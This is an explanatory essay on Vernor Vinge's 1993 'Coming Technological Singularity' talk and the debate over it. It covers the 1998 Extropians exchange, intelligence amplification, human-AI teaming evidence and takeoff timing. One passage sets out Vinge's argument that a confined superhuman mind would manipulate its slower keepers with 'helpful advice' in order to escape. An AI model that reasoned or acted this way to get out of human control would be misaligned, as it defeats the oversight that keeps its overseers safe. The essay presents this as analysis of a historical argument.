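# Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" and the debate over it

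## What did Vinge argue in 1993, and how did the debate begin?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which technology produces minds more intelligent than any human's, and after which people can no longer easily foresee or follow progress. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the idea its name and its best-known form. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* shared the 1993 Hugo Award, a major science fiction prize, with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. In March 1993, Vinge told a NASA symposium in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Readers have since disputed nearly every part of the claim, including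 which kind of mind would come first, when it would arrive, how fast the change would be, and whether people could survive it.

### From the Omni column to the NASA talk

The idea took about ten years to reach that form. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes a 2001 interview in which Vinge traced the phrase "technological singularity" to a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that soon after anyone built a human-equivalent intelligence, the creative impetus would no longer come from people, and what followed would be in some sense unknowable. In January 1983 he published a column of about 900 words in *Omni*, a popular science magazine that also ran fiction. He calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

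The column compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. Vinge also wrote that an author setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, because uninterrupted progress would lead to a world that no one could make intelligible.

Vinge set out his reasoning in a 1993 talk at a symposium held in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March, according to the published proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). NASA's catalogue entry for *Vision 21* (1993) says the symposium aimed to encourage thinking across disciplines about the exploration and development of space over the next thousand years. Vinge was one of four keynote speakers, with the roboticist Hans Moravec, Carol Stoker and Myron Krueger. He was discussing a much nearer future, and remarked that he would be more comfortable viewing such events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

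A slightly changed version, *The coming technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), appeared on pages 88 to 95 of the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine descended from the *Whole Earth Catalog*. A shortened text, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), also appeared on a Carnegie Mellon University website. It keeps the argument and the dates but omits some asides, including a passage on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and a remark that the Internet might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. Vinge let anyone copy and translate the full essay if they kept the copyright notice, which probably helped it spread as much as either printing did.

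### What he took from von Neumann and Good

Vinge credited two precursors in particular. One was John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of the electronic computer. In a posthumous tribute in 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Vinge found the word "singularity" there, along with the idea of a limit to foresight. But he believed von Neumann was thinking of ordinary progress, though a great deal of it. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he expected a surplus of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. He associated this future with the biologist Gunther Stent, who in 1969 had forecast an end to progress.

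Vinge took the idea of runaway machine improvement from the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could presumably do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

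Vinge accepted all of this except the proviso. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also joined the two borrowed ideas in a way that neither of his sources had. In Ulam's recollection, the pace of change makes the future impossible to foresee. Vinge argued that it will be impossible to foresee because the minds doing the inventing will no longer be human. Good wrote about machines, but Vinge allowed for several kinds of superhuman mind.

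### The argument

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network and its users might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The link between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human brain directly. Vinge called the routes that build on human intelligence "intelligence amplification" (IA), and he thought they were likely to be easier than building a machine mind from scratch.

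Vinge saw the number of routes as another reason for confidence that one of them would succeed. But by his own account the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and in a later reprint, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2013) added that the fourth depends on it indirectly. The four routes are therefore closer to one chance than to four independent ones, because they all need hardware to keep improving and need that improvement to be enough.

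Hardware had improved along what Vinge called an "amazingly steady curve" for decades, and largely on that basis he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He acknowledged that better hardware alone would not produce minds. He expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. He also described how the forecast could fail. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, or the philosophers' arguments against machine minds might be right. In that case hardware would level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would own some very powerful computers, but none would ever become self-aware, and the result would look like a golden age and also be the end of progress.

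If one of the routes does work, Vinge argued, progress will speed up because a better mind is driving it, and that mind can help create still better minds on a shorter time scale. He supported this with an analogy to animals and humans. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, since each variation has to be tried out in the world. Humans can run the trial in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such trials at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals.

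That gap limits foresight, because every existing model of the future, including the novelist's, assumes that something like human beings will make the decisions and discoveries. Once that assumption no longer holds, the models fail, and Vinge named this point the Singularity. He meant the word as a mathematician might. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he explained it as a place where some regularity is lost, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite.

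Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind while arguing that no one could safely confine one. If you were confined to your house, with limited contact with masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, one hour of their time would be about 114 years of yours. Sooner or later, he argued, you would think of some "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Vinge called this kind of mind, human in quality but much faster, weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity is a mind better than ours in kind. He admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but he asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would reach a single human insight even after a thousand years of thinking.

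The expected answer is no, and the example illustrates well that speed and quality are different. It does not show that the weak kind would stay weak. Vinge noted in passing that the answer might change if the dog's mind were "cleverly rewired" and then run fast. A dog cannot do that rewiring, but a human mind running a million times faster might at least attempt it. Whether it would succeed depends on how hard intelligence is to improve, and the example provides no evidence about that. Vinge thought that most speculation had focused on the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow the Singularity.

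### Early reactions and the Extropians list

Science fiction writers soon took up the idea or made fun of it. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1994 piece in *Science Fiction Eye* that treats talk of the Singularity as an illness whose sufferers find microelectronics boring and genetic engineering obsolete. Ken MacLeod's novel *The Stone Canal* (1996) includes a vow to control the Singularity as people once learned to control fire. The Australian writer Damien Broderick published a book about the idea, *The Spike*, in 1997.

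The more earnest argument took place on the Extropians list, an email discussion list for people interested in using technology to go beyond human limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, was a member. In *Nanotechnology*, a message from November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, in *Fortune* magazine. He promoted the "far more powerful" technologies of intelligence enhancement, and complained that other subscribers had talked about getting in touch but none had done so.

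By then two versions of Vinge's claim were circulating, both from Vinge himself. He had told *Wired* in 1995 that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", in an interview excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions. But in a post to the list, *RE: What is the singularity?*, Broderick quotes Vinge as calling his singularity "really quite limited". In that version, Vinge claimed only that people would plausibly create superhuman intelligences in the near historical future, and that prediction beyond that point would be qualitatively different from earlier futurism. Broderick added that enthusiasts, himself included, were taking the idea much further than Vinge did.

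### The 1998 exchange

Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, tried to settle what the claim was and whether it held up. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) wrote that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one point for long. He therefore limited the discussion to Vinge's views. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings in up to 1,500 words each, according to Hanson's *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998). Thirteen did so, and Vinge answered each of them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, the discussion was open to anyone on the Extropians list. In *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Hanson (1998) told subscribers beforehand that Vinge had warned that his teaching might make him slow or brief.

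Good, Stent, Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian were all invited to comment, but none did. Their absence affects how much weight the exchange deserves. Those who commented were mostly novelists and people already active in futurist circles. They offered some criticism, but few of them worked on building intelligent machines. An anthology later reprinted eight of the thirteen comments as *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

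Several commenters began by analyzing the concept. The philosopher Nick Bostrom found three separate claims in it: verticality (technological progress becomes extremely fast), superintelligence (minds greater than human ones come into existence) and unpredictability (we cannot know what lies beyond). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which were part of the definition. If the first two came true but the third did not, it was unclear whether there would have been no singularity or one that Vinge had been wrong about. Bostrom granted that the question was purely verbal, but he wanted it answered so that people would stop misunderstanding one another.

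Vinge replied by reducing the claim to two points. He said that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continued for another few years, and that progress would then take forms "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This made unpredictability a matter of degree, though he admitted that his intuition still favoured the stronger version. He dropped verticality from the definition, telling Bostrom that it was only a plausible side effect. He also agreed that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was that it suggested something becomes infinite, which he had never meant.

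Hanson thought the second point was now hard to object to, which left the dates. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman machines might well appear at some time in the next billion years, and that we can hardly picture the world they would make. Vinge was suggesting that it would all happen within a few decades, with the transformation itself taking a few years. The radical view differed from the ordinary one in its timing, and Hanson could find no analysis to support that timing, only the same comparison with natural selection.

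On 11 September, in a thread on the step from human-level to superhuman AI, Yudkowsky (1998) called Vinge's idea correct but too abstract to test. He said it needed a specific model with assumptions that an opponent could challenge, and offered his own model of a seed AI, a program that can improve itself but may be less able than a person. Hanson (1998) answered an hour later that he had asked about Vinge's concept precisely to avoid one "that becomes all things to all people". If Vinge would not defend it, Hanson said, he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported it. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that Vinge was busy and that a defence from somebody else counted too. Hanson was examining Vinge's own concept, whereas Yudkowsky regarded the Singularity as an event that happens to civilisations and Vinge as the person who had noticed it.

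Yudkowsky was right that whether the Singularity will happen does not depend on how well Vinge argued for it. But a single workable model shows at most that it could happen in one way, and Yudkowsky conceded that if it came through changes to the human brain instead, his description and conclusions would be irrelevant. This does not answer Hanson's question about dates.

Five days later Hanson forwarded a message from Vinge to the list under the heading *Singularity: Vinge responds*. In it Vinge (1998) repeated his two points and said that they left the form of the later world entirely open. For planning, he distinguished three scenarios: no Singularity, or none that anyone could recognise; a hard takeoff, meaning a very fast transition; and a soft takeoff, meaning a gradual one. He called betting foolish, but said he would put a very hard takeoff first and no Singularity second. His reason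 for thinking there might be no Singularity was that programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of large systems.

Hanson (1998) gave up 33 minutes after passing this on, beginning his answer to *Singularity: Vinge responds* with "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to support a discussion, but it now seemed to him to mean only "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would come, but kept them out of the concept and was unwilling to elaborate on them or defend them.

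Hanson's complaint about the concept is a little harsh, since Vinge had written in 1993 that superhumanity was the essence of the Singularity and was still saying so. Hanson had a stronger case on timing. The abstract of the 1993 essay opens with the thirty-year forecast, and the body contains the prediction of a change faster than any earlier technical revolution, so a critic could fairly expect Vinge to argue for both. By mid-September 1998, his arguments were a hardware trend for the date and an analogy with evolution for the speed.

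## Would machines or amplified people get there first?

In 1993 Vinge thought amplified people had the better chance. He called intelligence amplification (IA) "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. An IA project adds to a working mind, while an AI project must first work out what a mind is and then build one. Vinge believed people were already amplifying their intelligence without noticing, through every improvement in finding information or passing it on. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

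Vinge offered two precedents from biology and admitted that they were conjectural. Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, or cooperation between different organisms, is the great driving force in evolution. A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals. The second is an awkward precedent for intelligence amplification (IA), because in Cairns-Smith's account the organic adjunct eventually took over and the crystals dropped out.

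Vinge wanted researchers to take networks and interfaces as seriously as AI, and he listed projects to pursue. Some were close to being products, such as portable access to computers and networks, and "groupware" that would make a team on a local network more effective than its members. He thought the fastest progress was on the Internet as a tool combining people and machines. In his view, computer systems would already have collapsed under their own complexity if administrators couldn't consult the "group mind" of USENET, a network of discussion forums. Portable access and the Internet have since spread to billions of people, but it is hard to say how much more intelligent people are with these tools than without them. Chess teams, joint work with AI and brain interfaces are easier to assess because people have measured their results.

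### Chess teams

By 1993 chess programs could beat almost every human player. Vinge proposed letting human-computer teams into tournaments, to find out whether a person could use that power to get "something even better". Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, introduced such a format in 1998, according to a review of chess research, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026). Each player consulted chess programs, known as engines, during the game. In "freestyle" chess, which followed, a team could include any number of people and engines.

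Eight large freestyle chess tournaments took place online from 2005 to 2008. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reports that an outsider team won one of them against a field that included three grandmasters with computer support. The winners were amateurs, and Kasparov concluded that managing several engines well could make up for weaker chess.

Teaming people with chess engines seems to have helped, but by less than its reputation suggests. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, says that the teams outperformed both the best humans and the best machines of the time. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer scientist Ken Regan compared 850 team performances with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years, using a later and stronger engine to judge the moves. Teams gave 42 of the 50 performances that most often matched that engine's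 choice of move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than those of the computers alone.

Engines then improved a great deal. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think and may use engines, is the nearest thing today to the contest Vinge wanted. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. He had once beaten strong opponents by finding moves whose value lay further ahead than the engines of the day could search. After engines began using neural networks, he could find very few such moves.

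The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins, and all ten wins resulted from one player's sudden death (Tani 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten people shared the title.

These draws do not prove that the players contribute nothing. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two sufficiently strong engines will draw whoever supervises them, so a better partnership would not change the result. But the review also describes a problem that does not depend on chess being a draw. Once a machine is much better than a person at some decision, the person has few chances to improve its choice and many to make it worse. People are left with choosing, tuning and overseeing the machines.

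Machines may take over even that work. Shoresh paired a chess engine with a program trained to imitate human players, and found that the two together could in principle do better than either alone. A network trained to recognise which partner had the advantage was better at it than a chess expert.

### People and AI on other tasks

Experiments on people working with AI make two easily confused comparisons. Let P(H), P(A) and P(H+A) be the performance of the person, the AI, and the two together. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* defines augmentation as P(H+A) − P(H), the gain over the person alone. Synergy is P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}, the gain over whichever of the two does better alone.

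A team of a person and a machine shows augmentation if it outperforms the person alone, and synergy if it also outperforms the machine alone. Amplified people can reach superhuman performance before machines do only if there is synergy, because without it the machine would do at least as well by itself.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, found a gain of 0.53 over people alone across 1,955 results. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than the better partner. The margin of error on that last figure runs from 0.18 to 0.52, which is enough to show that the loss persists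 but not that it has grown since 2024.

Results varied widely around the averages. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams tended to beat both partners when the person alone was better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the work, combinations looked most promising for creating content. If the first pattern holds, teams will beat both partners less often as machines overtake people on more tasks, as happened in chess.

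Berger, Burton and colleagues object in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) that most experiments gave people no chance to learn how to use their AI partner. The typical study was one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only 10 of the 74 studies they re-examined had conditions that gave such feedback. Synergy was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its answers, synergy was −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it, though the positive figure was again uncertain.

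None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them may explain the difference. The objection is still fair, because Vinge had in mind people who would live with their machines for years, and a half-hour session with an unfamiliar program is weak evidence of how they would perform. The 171 results also come only from tasks on which researchers could score an AI by itself, which leaves out work that still needs a person.

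### Brain interfaces

Vinge also hoped for a direct connection between brain and computer. He thought a slow link might be feasible without targeting exactly the right neurons, because people could learn to use whichever ones it reached. Even 100 bits per second, he wrote, would be of great use to stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. A link into the optic nerve might carry about 1 million bits per second, but it would require detailed knowledge of how vision is wired and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding such a link alongside the brain's existing pathways would be harder still, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the connection.

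Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, reported in 2024 that its first patient had controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second. Its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. In 2025 a competitor, Paradromics, reported more than 200 bits per second from an implant in sheep. The company tested the equipment by playing coded sounds to the sheep and working out from their brain activity which sounds they were hearing. The sheep were not trying to communicate, so the figure does not mean that a patient could express 200 bits per second.

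In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister gave a reason to doubt that a brain link could amplify people. They estimated that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information per second. A fast typist, for example, makes about ten keystrokes a second, but English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit. They obtained similar figures for other skills, although the senses take in about a billion bits per second. They predicted that a brain link for Elon Musk would also carry about 10 bits per second, so he might as well use a telephone.

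If human behaviour is limited to 10 bits per second, the Neuralink patient was already close to that limit, and Vinge asked for ten times more than a stroke patient could use. His faster link would meet the same limit on output from the brain. The limit is less damaging to the embryo idea, because it concerns deliberate choices and most of what the brain does is not deliberate. A machine connected to the stages that handle a billion bits per second might change what a person perceives or understands without increasing how fast the person can act. No one has shown that this would work, but the limit on behaviour does not rule it out.

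### The positions of 1998

Little of this evidence existed when the Extropians debated Vinge's essay, and they disagreed about the route as much as about the date. Vinge's fiction had leaned towards amplified people. Hal Finney reminded the list that in the novel *Marooned in Realtime* the Singularity does not appear to come from advanced AI. Technology gives people something like telepathy, and their minds seem to be joining into one.

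Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, thought closer integration of humans and machines was the most likely source of superintelligence. He expected superintelligence to spread quickly among many people and to be absorbed into companies and markets instead of overturning them.

Bostrom's answer depended on how difficult the software would be. Given powerful enough hardware, he thought methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms would probably produce superintelligence within a few years. If they did not, and if scanning a brain was possible by then, the first superintelligences might be uploads, human minds copied into computers and run faster. Hanson had the impression that Vinge rejected this scenario, but Vinge replied that he had not ruled it out. He said uploading had the "special virtue" of avoiding most arguments that machine minds are impossible,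 since it copies a mind that already exists. In its simplest form, though, he thought it would give only weak superhumanity.

Yudkowsky is the commentator most associated with machines, but on his account amplified people might well come first and then soon lose their lead. The first stage would bring a person with superhuman ability in at least one area, and a period of upheaval that might last a generation. Such people would then write a seed AI, usually in under a year, and the rest would be very fast. He preferred to go straight to the AI because he feared that the long first stage would lead to war fought with nanotechnology.

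Damien Sullivan, another commentator, suggested that the Singularity had in a sense already happened or was under way, because language, money, writing and law had joined people into organisations that could do what no individual could. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them. A chief executive's decisions rest on more earlier work by others than any one person could do. Sullivan thought direct links between brains would transform individual lives but would mostly make organisations more efficient at what they already did.

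This is a serious problem for the broadest version of IA. If a network and its users can count as a superhuman mind, it is hard to see why Boeing can't. Vinge could reply that firms have not set off runaway growth in intelligence, but that changes the test from whether something exceeds an individual human to whether it can make itself much smarter. Firms have to work with people whose intelligence stays about the same.

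Vinge had some sympathy with Sullivan's picture. His ranking of 15 September 1998 put a very hard takeoff first, and he expected it to happen in "fine-grained" distributed systems, meaning networks of very many small computing parts. The possibility of no Singularity came second. IA tied for third with what he called Metaman, after Gregory Stock's book about humanity and its machines merging into a global organism. He expected the Metaman version to be very gentle, and recalled that someone at an AI conference in 1982 had thought it happened centuries ago.

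So Vinge now thought the route he had called much easier in 1993 was less likely than no Singularity at all. He did not explain the change, but he did agree that IA might be slow to develop, which could let a harder route get there first. He still thought IA could become explosive once it arrived, and that it might grow out of research the public had not noticed.

### Was amplification safer?

Vinge had hoped that IA would also be the safer route, since it would let people take part in what came next. By the end of the essay he had given up that hope, and was sure of little except that the IA proposals deserved consideration and might provide more options. An early reader had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have taught humans to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch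 might be much more benign than an amplified human one, with its "kernel based on fang and talon".

This is a good reason not to assume that amplified people would be kind, but a weaker reason to prefer machines. Evolution also gave humans their affection for children and friends, and a machine mind built from scratch would lack that affection unless its designers knew how to put it in.

Vinge later softened the point about elites. In a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said that people who became smarter along with their machines would probably be more benign than most elites of the past, though he still found the prospect unsettling. He also thought that if the transition took years, amplification might help people understand it as it happened. Moravec had told Vinge in 1982 that he intended to "ride that curve" and expected it to make sense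 to him throughout.

The hope has returned in a different form. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky, who now opposes building superintelligence, and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the work. They suggest using the time to make some people more intelligent through biotechnology, who might then work out how to build a superintelligent machine safely. Vinge saw IA as a way of reaching the Singularity, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want it as preparation, with machines held back until people are ready.

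The plan depends on the halt, but Vinge had argued in 1993 that the advantages of automation are so great that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else" gets it first. Without a halt, enhancement is probably too slow. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that choosing among a typical set of embryos by genetic score would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better genetic prediction would raise that figure, and editing genes might raise it much further, but a child born through either method would still need about twenty years to become a researcher. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait, but no one knows how to do it.

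The objection about elites also remains. Supporters can answer that people somewhat cleverer than today's best scientists would still be recognisably human, and that we know far more about what humans want than about what an unfamiliar machine would want. That answer is most convincing for small improvements, because the larger the enhancement, the less we can infer about the result from our experience of ordinary people.

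## When would it happen, and how fast?

In March 1993, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023. He also said he would be surprised if it were created before 2005 or after 2030. He added this range because Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for the last thirty years, and Vinge did not want a date that kept moving later as time passed.

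Vinge's range of dates is a better test than his 2023 date because it is about the event itself. The 2023 date is about having the means to create a superhuman mind, so it could be right even though no one had built one by then. Whether it was right depends on whether the methods of 2023 turn out to be enough. The range is still imprecise, because "surprised" leaves open how unlikely he thought a later date was.

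Vinge kept to the range for at least seventeen years. In a 2003 note, he said it was still reasonable. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, explored futures without a Singularity but still considered it the most likely outcome barring a catastrophe. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), he stood by 2030, with the same condition. When friends asked in 2010 whether things were on schedule, he repeated the same range (Vinge, 2010).

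Other contributors to the 2008 issue expected a longer wait. The roboticist Rodney Brooks strongly suspected that truly intelligent machines would not arrive before 2030, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that the Singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore thought it unlikely, at least for a long time, and said he didn't know why he felt that way.

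### Why 2005 to 2030?

Vinge based his dates mainly on hardware, so they depended on how far computers were from matching a brain. In August 1992 the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on building a machine that thinks, and the participants disagreed widely about the size of that gap. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion.

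Converting those factors into years requires an assumption about how fast hardware improves, and Vinge did not state one. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, a factor of a thousand takes about ten doublings, or 15 years, and a factor of ten billion takes about 33 doublings, or 50 years. Counting from 1992, parity would arrive in 2007 or in 2042. Vinge's range is close to the majority's range of 2002 to 2032.

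The timing is a little too tight for a Singularity by 2030, because Vinge also expected the software to lag until hardware was "substantially more powerful" than the brain. He gave no figure for this margin. If hardware had to be a thousand times as powerful as the brain, it would need another 15 years after matching it, and so would have to match it by 2015. In that case, the brain could have been at most about 40,000 times as powerful as the hardware of 1992, which is near the optimistic end of the workshop's estimates.

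Hardware kept improving. In the 2008 issue, the science writer John Horgan used a figure of 10 quadrillion operations per second for the brain, based on a quadrillion connections that each handle about ten signals a second. Japan's K computer passed that speed in 2011. But the neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that the brain also computes through genetic, hormonal and other processes, which could raise its capacity by many orders of magnitude. Nobody has settled how much computing the brain does, and the answer matters less than it did in 1992, because the AI systems of 2026 are not copies of a brain and their builders did not need to know its capacity.

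### Murphy's Counterpoint

Faster hardware is of little use if no one knows what to run on it. Alexander Chislenko, one of the commentators in 1998, imagined being able to model the intelligence of a small insect and then waiting forty years for computers with a million times the speed and memory. The result, he wrote, would be "a lot of very fast insects".

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would never happen. In his reply to the commentators, he pretended to be writing in 2050 and explained why it had obviously never been possible. He thought the most likely barrier was a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Going from 1 unit of hardware effectiveness to 1,000 would therefore improve software by the same amount as going from 1,000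 to 1,000,000. Even if hardware improved exponentially, software would improve only at a steady pace.

Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he called his wording of it "a bungle" because it did not define effectiveness. Yet by 2003 he considered software complexity the strongest argument against the Singularity, and wrote that he had missed it in his original account of how the Singularity might fail.

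The 2007 talk described how bad software could also stop hardware progress. In this future, which Vinge called the "Age of Failed Dreams", attempts to exploit more powerful computers fail so badly that people have to abandon them. Customers then see no reason to buy better machines, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though nobody has reached a physical limit. In 1993 he had instead expected hardware to level off because engineers could not automate its design.

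Vinge also proposed an early sign of which future was coming. If programmers kept building large systems by deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they began getting results from very powerful hardware by "non-deterministic, biological approaches", the Singularity was probably on its way. He guessed in 1998 that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in biological terms. He answered the objection that no one would trust an unpredictable system with human lives by citing Lassie as an example of people's long reliance on animals.

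This was a good guess. Neural networks began to dominate image recognition in 2012, within the period he predicted. They are loosely modelled on brain cells and learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Today's language models are neural networks, and they usually choose their words partly at random. Their developers often cannot say why a model gave a particular answer. Ordinary engineering has not disappeared, though, and the new systems now do much of it.

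It is less clear that neural networks have escaped Murphy's Counterpoint. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a language model has tended to reduce its errors in predicting text by a roughly constant percentage, which looks much like the diminishing return Vinge feared. But small reductions in errors have brought large gains in what the models can do. The evaluation organisation METR measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that AI can complete half the time. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) puts this length at about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. Whether software has kept up with hardware depends on how effectiveness is measured, which Vinge did not specify.

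### Surge or Singularity?

Vinge's claims about speed were more dramatic than his claims about dates. In 1993 he wrote that we would be in the post-human era "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman mind appeared. In his 2003 notes he wrote that a hard takeoff would take a few hundred hours and a soft takeoff would take decades, perhaps more than a century.

Vinge's main argument was still the analogy with evolution, in which machines outpace human thought as human thought outpaced natural selection. By 2008 he had added a second argument, quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity*, that malicious software can spread extremely fast, as the Slammer worm did. Slammer infected most of the vulnerable computers on the Internet within minutes in 2003, which showed how quickly a finished program can copy itself. But a takeoff also requires the program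 to improve, which Slammer did not do.

Max More accepted that machines would reach human level and that running them faster would give weak superhumanity, but he doubted that much would follow quickly and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and their cognitive scientists have not made anyone much smarter. A very fast mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments. To change the world it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations, and businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

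Vinge answered More by referring him back to the simulation argument. In reply to another commentator, he added that superhuman minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on the people left behind. That would remove delays from human institutions but not from experiments, and the new minds would first have to build their infrastructure at the speed the existing infrastructure allows.

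Hanson attacked the simulation argument. He read Vinge as claiming that faster processors bring faster progress, which history seemed to contradict. Progress had accelerated greatly over the previous hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and computers had become enormously faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

In a reply preserved in a selection from the Extropians email list (1998), Hal Finney wrote that machine simulations would be larger and more detailed than human ones, as well as faster. The chess computer Deep Blue, he wrote, could already examine billions of positions without a mistake. He suggested that computers might hardly matter below some threshold. If the world's total computing power grew to thousands and then billions of times that of all human brains, and programs could use it as well as people use theirs, problem-solving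 ability might grow by a similar factor.

Hanson granted that this was a plausible way to think about growth, but said it implied a doubling time of perhaps two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge. It would still be far outside ordinary experience, since at 3% growth a year the world economy takes more than twenty years to double. Growth ten times faster would fit More's word "surge", and many people living through it would probably not care that it fell short of a singularity.

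Hanson's other objection was that improvement gets harder. People who expect an explosion tend to imagine an engineer that makes itself 1% smarter and then, being smarter, gains the next 1% more quickly, which assumes that the second 1% is no harder to find than the first. Hanson thought the engineer would use up the easiest improvements first, just as schools teach the most valuable concepts first and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Better computers had made chip engineers more capable for decades, but their design problems had also become harder, so Moore's law had not accelerated.

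### How a runaway would work

The most explicit argument for a runaway came from Yudkowsky. Hanson called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, and quoted it on the Extropians email list. At the existing rate of progress, Yudkowsky estimated, computers would match humans around 2035. Suppose that human-level computers then take over the work of designing computers, and need two years to double their own speed. The next doubling takes them two years of their own time as well, but they now think twice as fast, so only one year passes outside. The third takes six months. The total is

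2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years,

after which computing power has become infinite.

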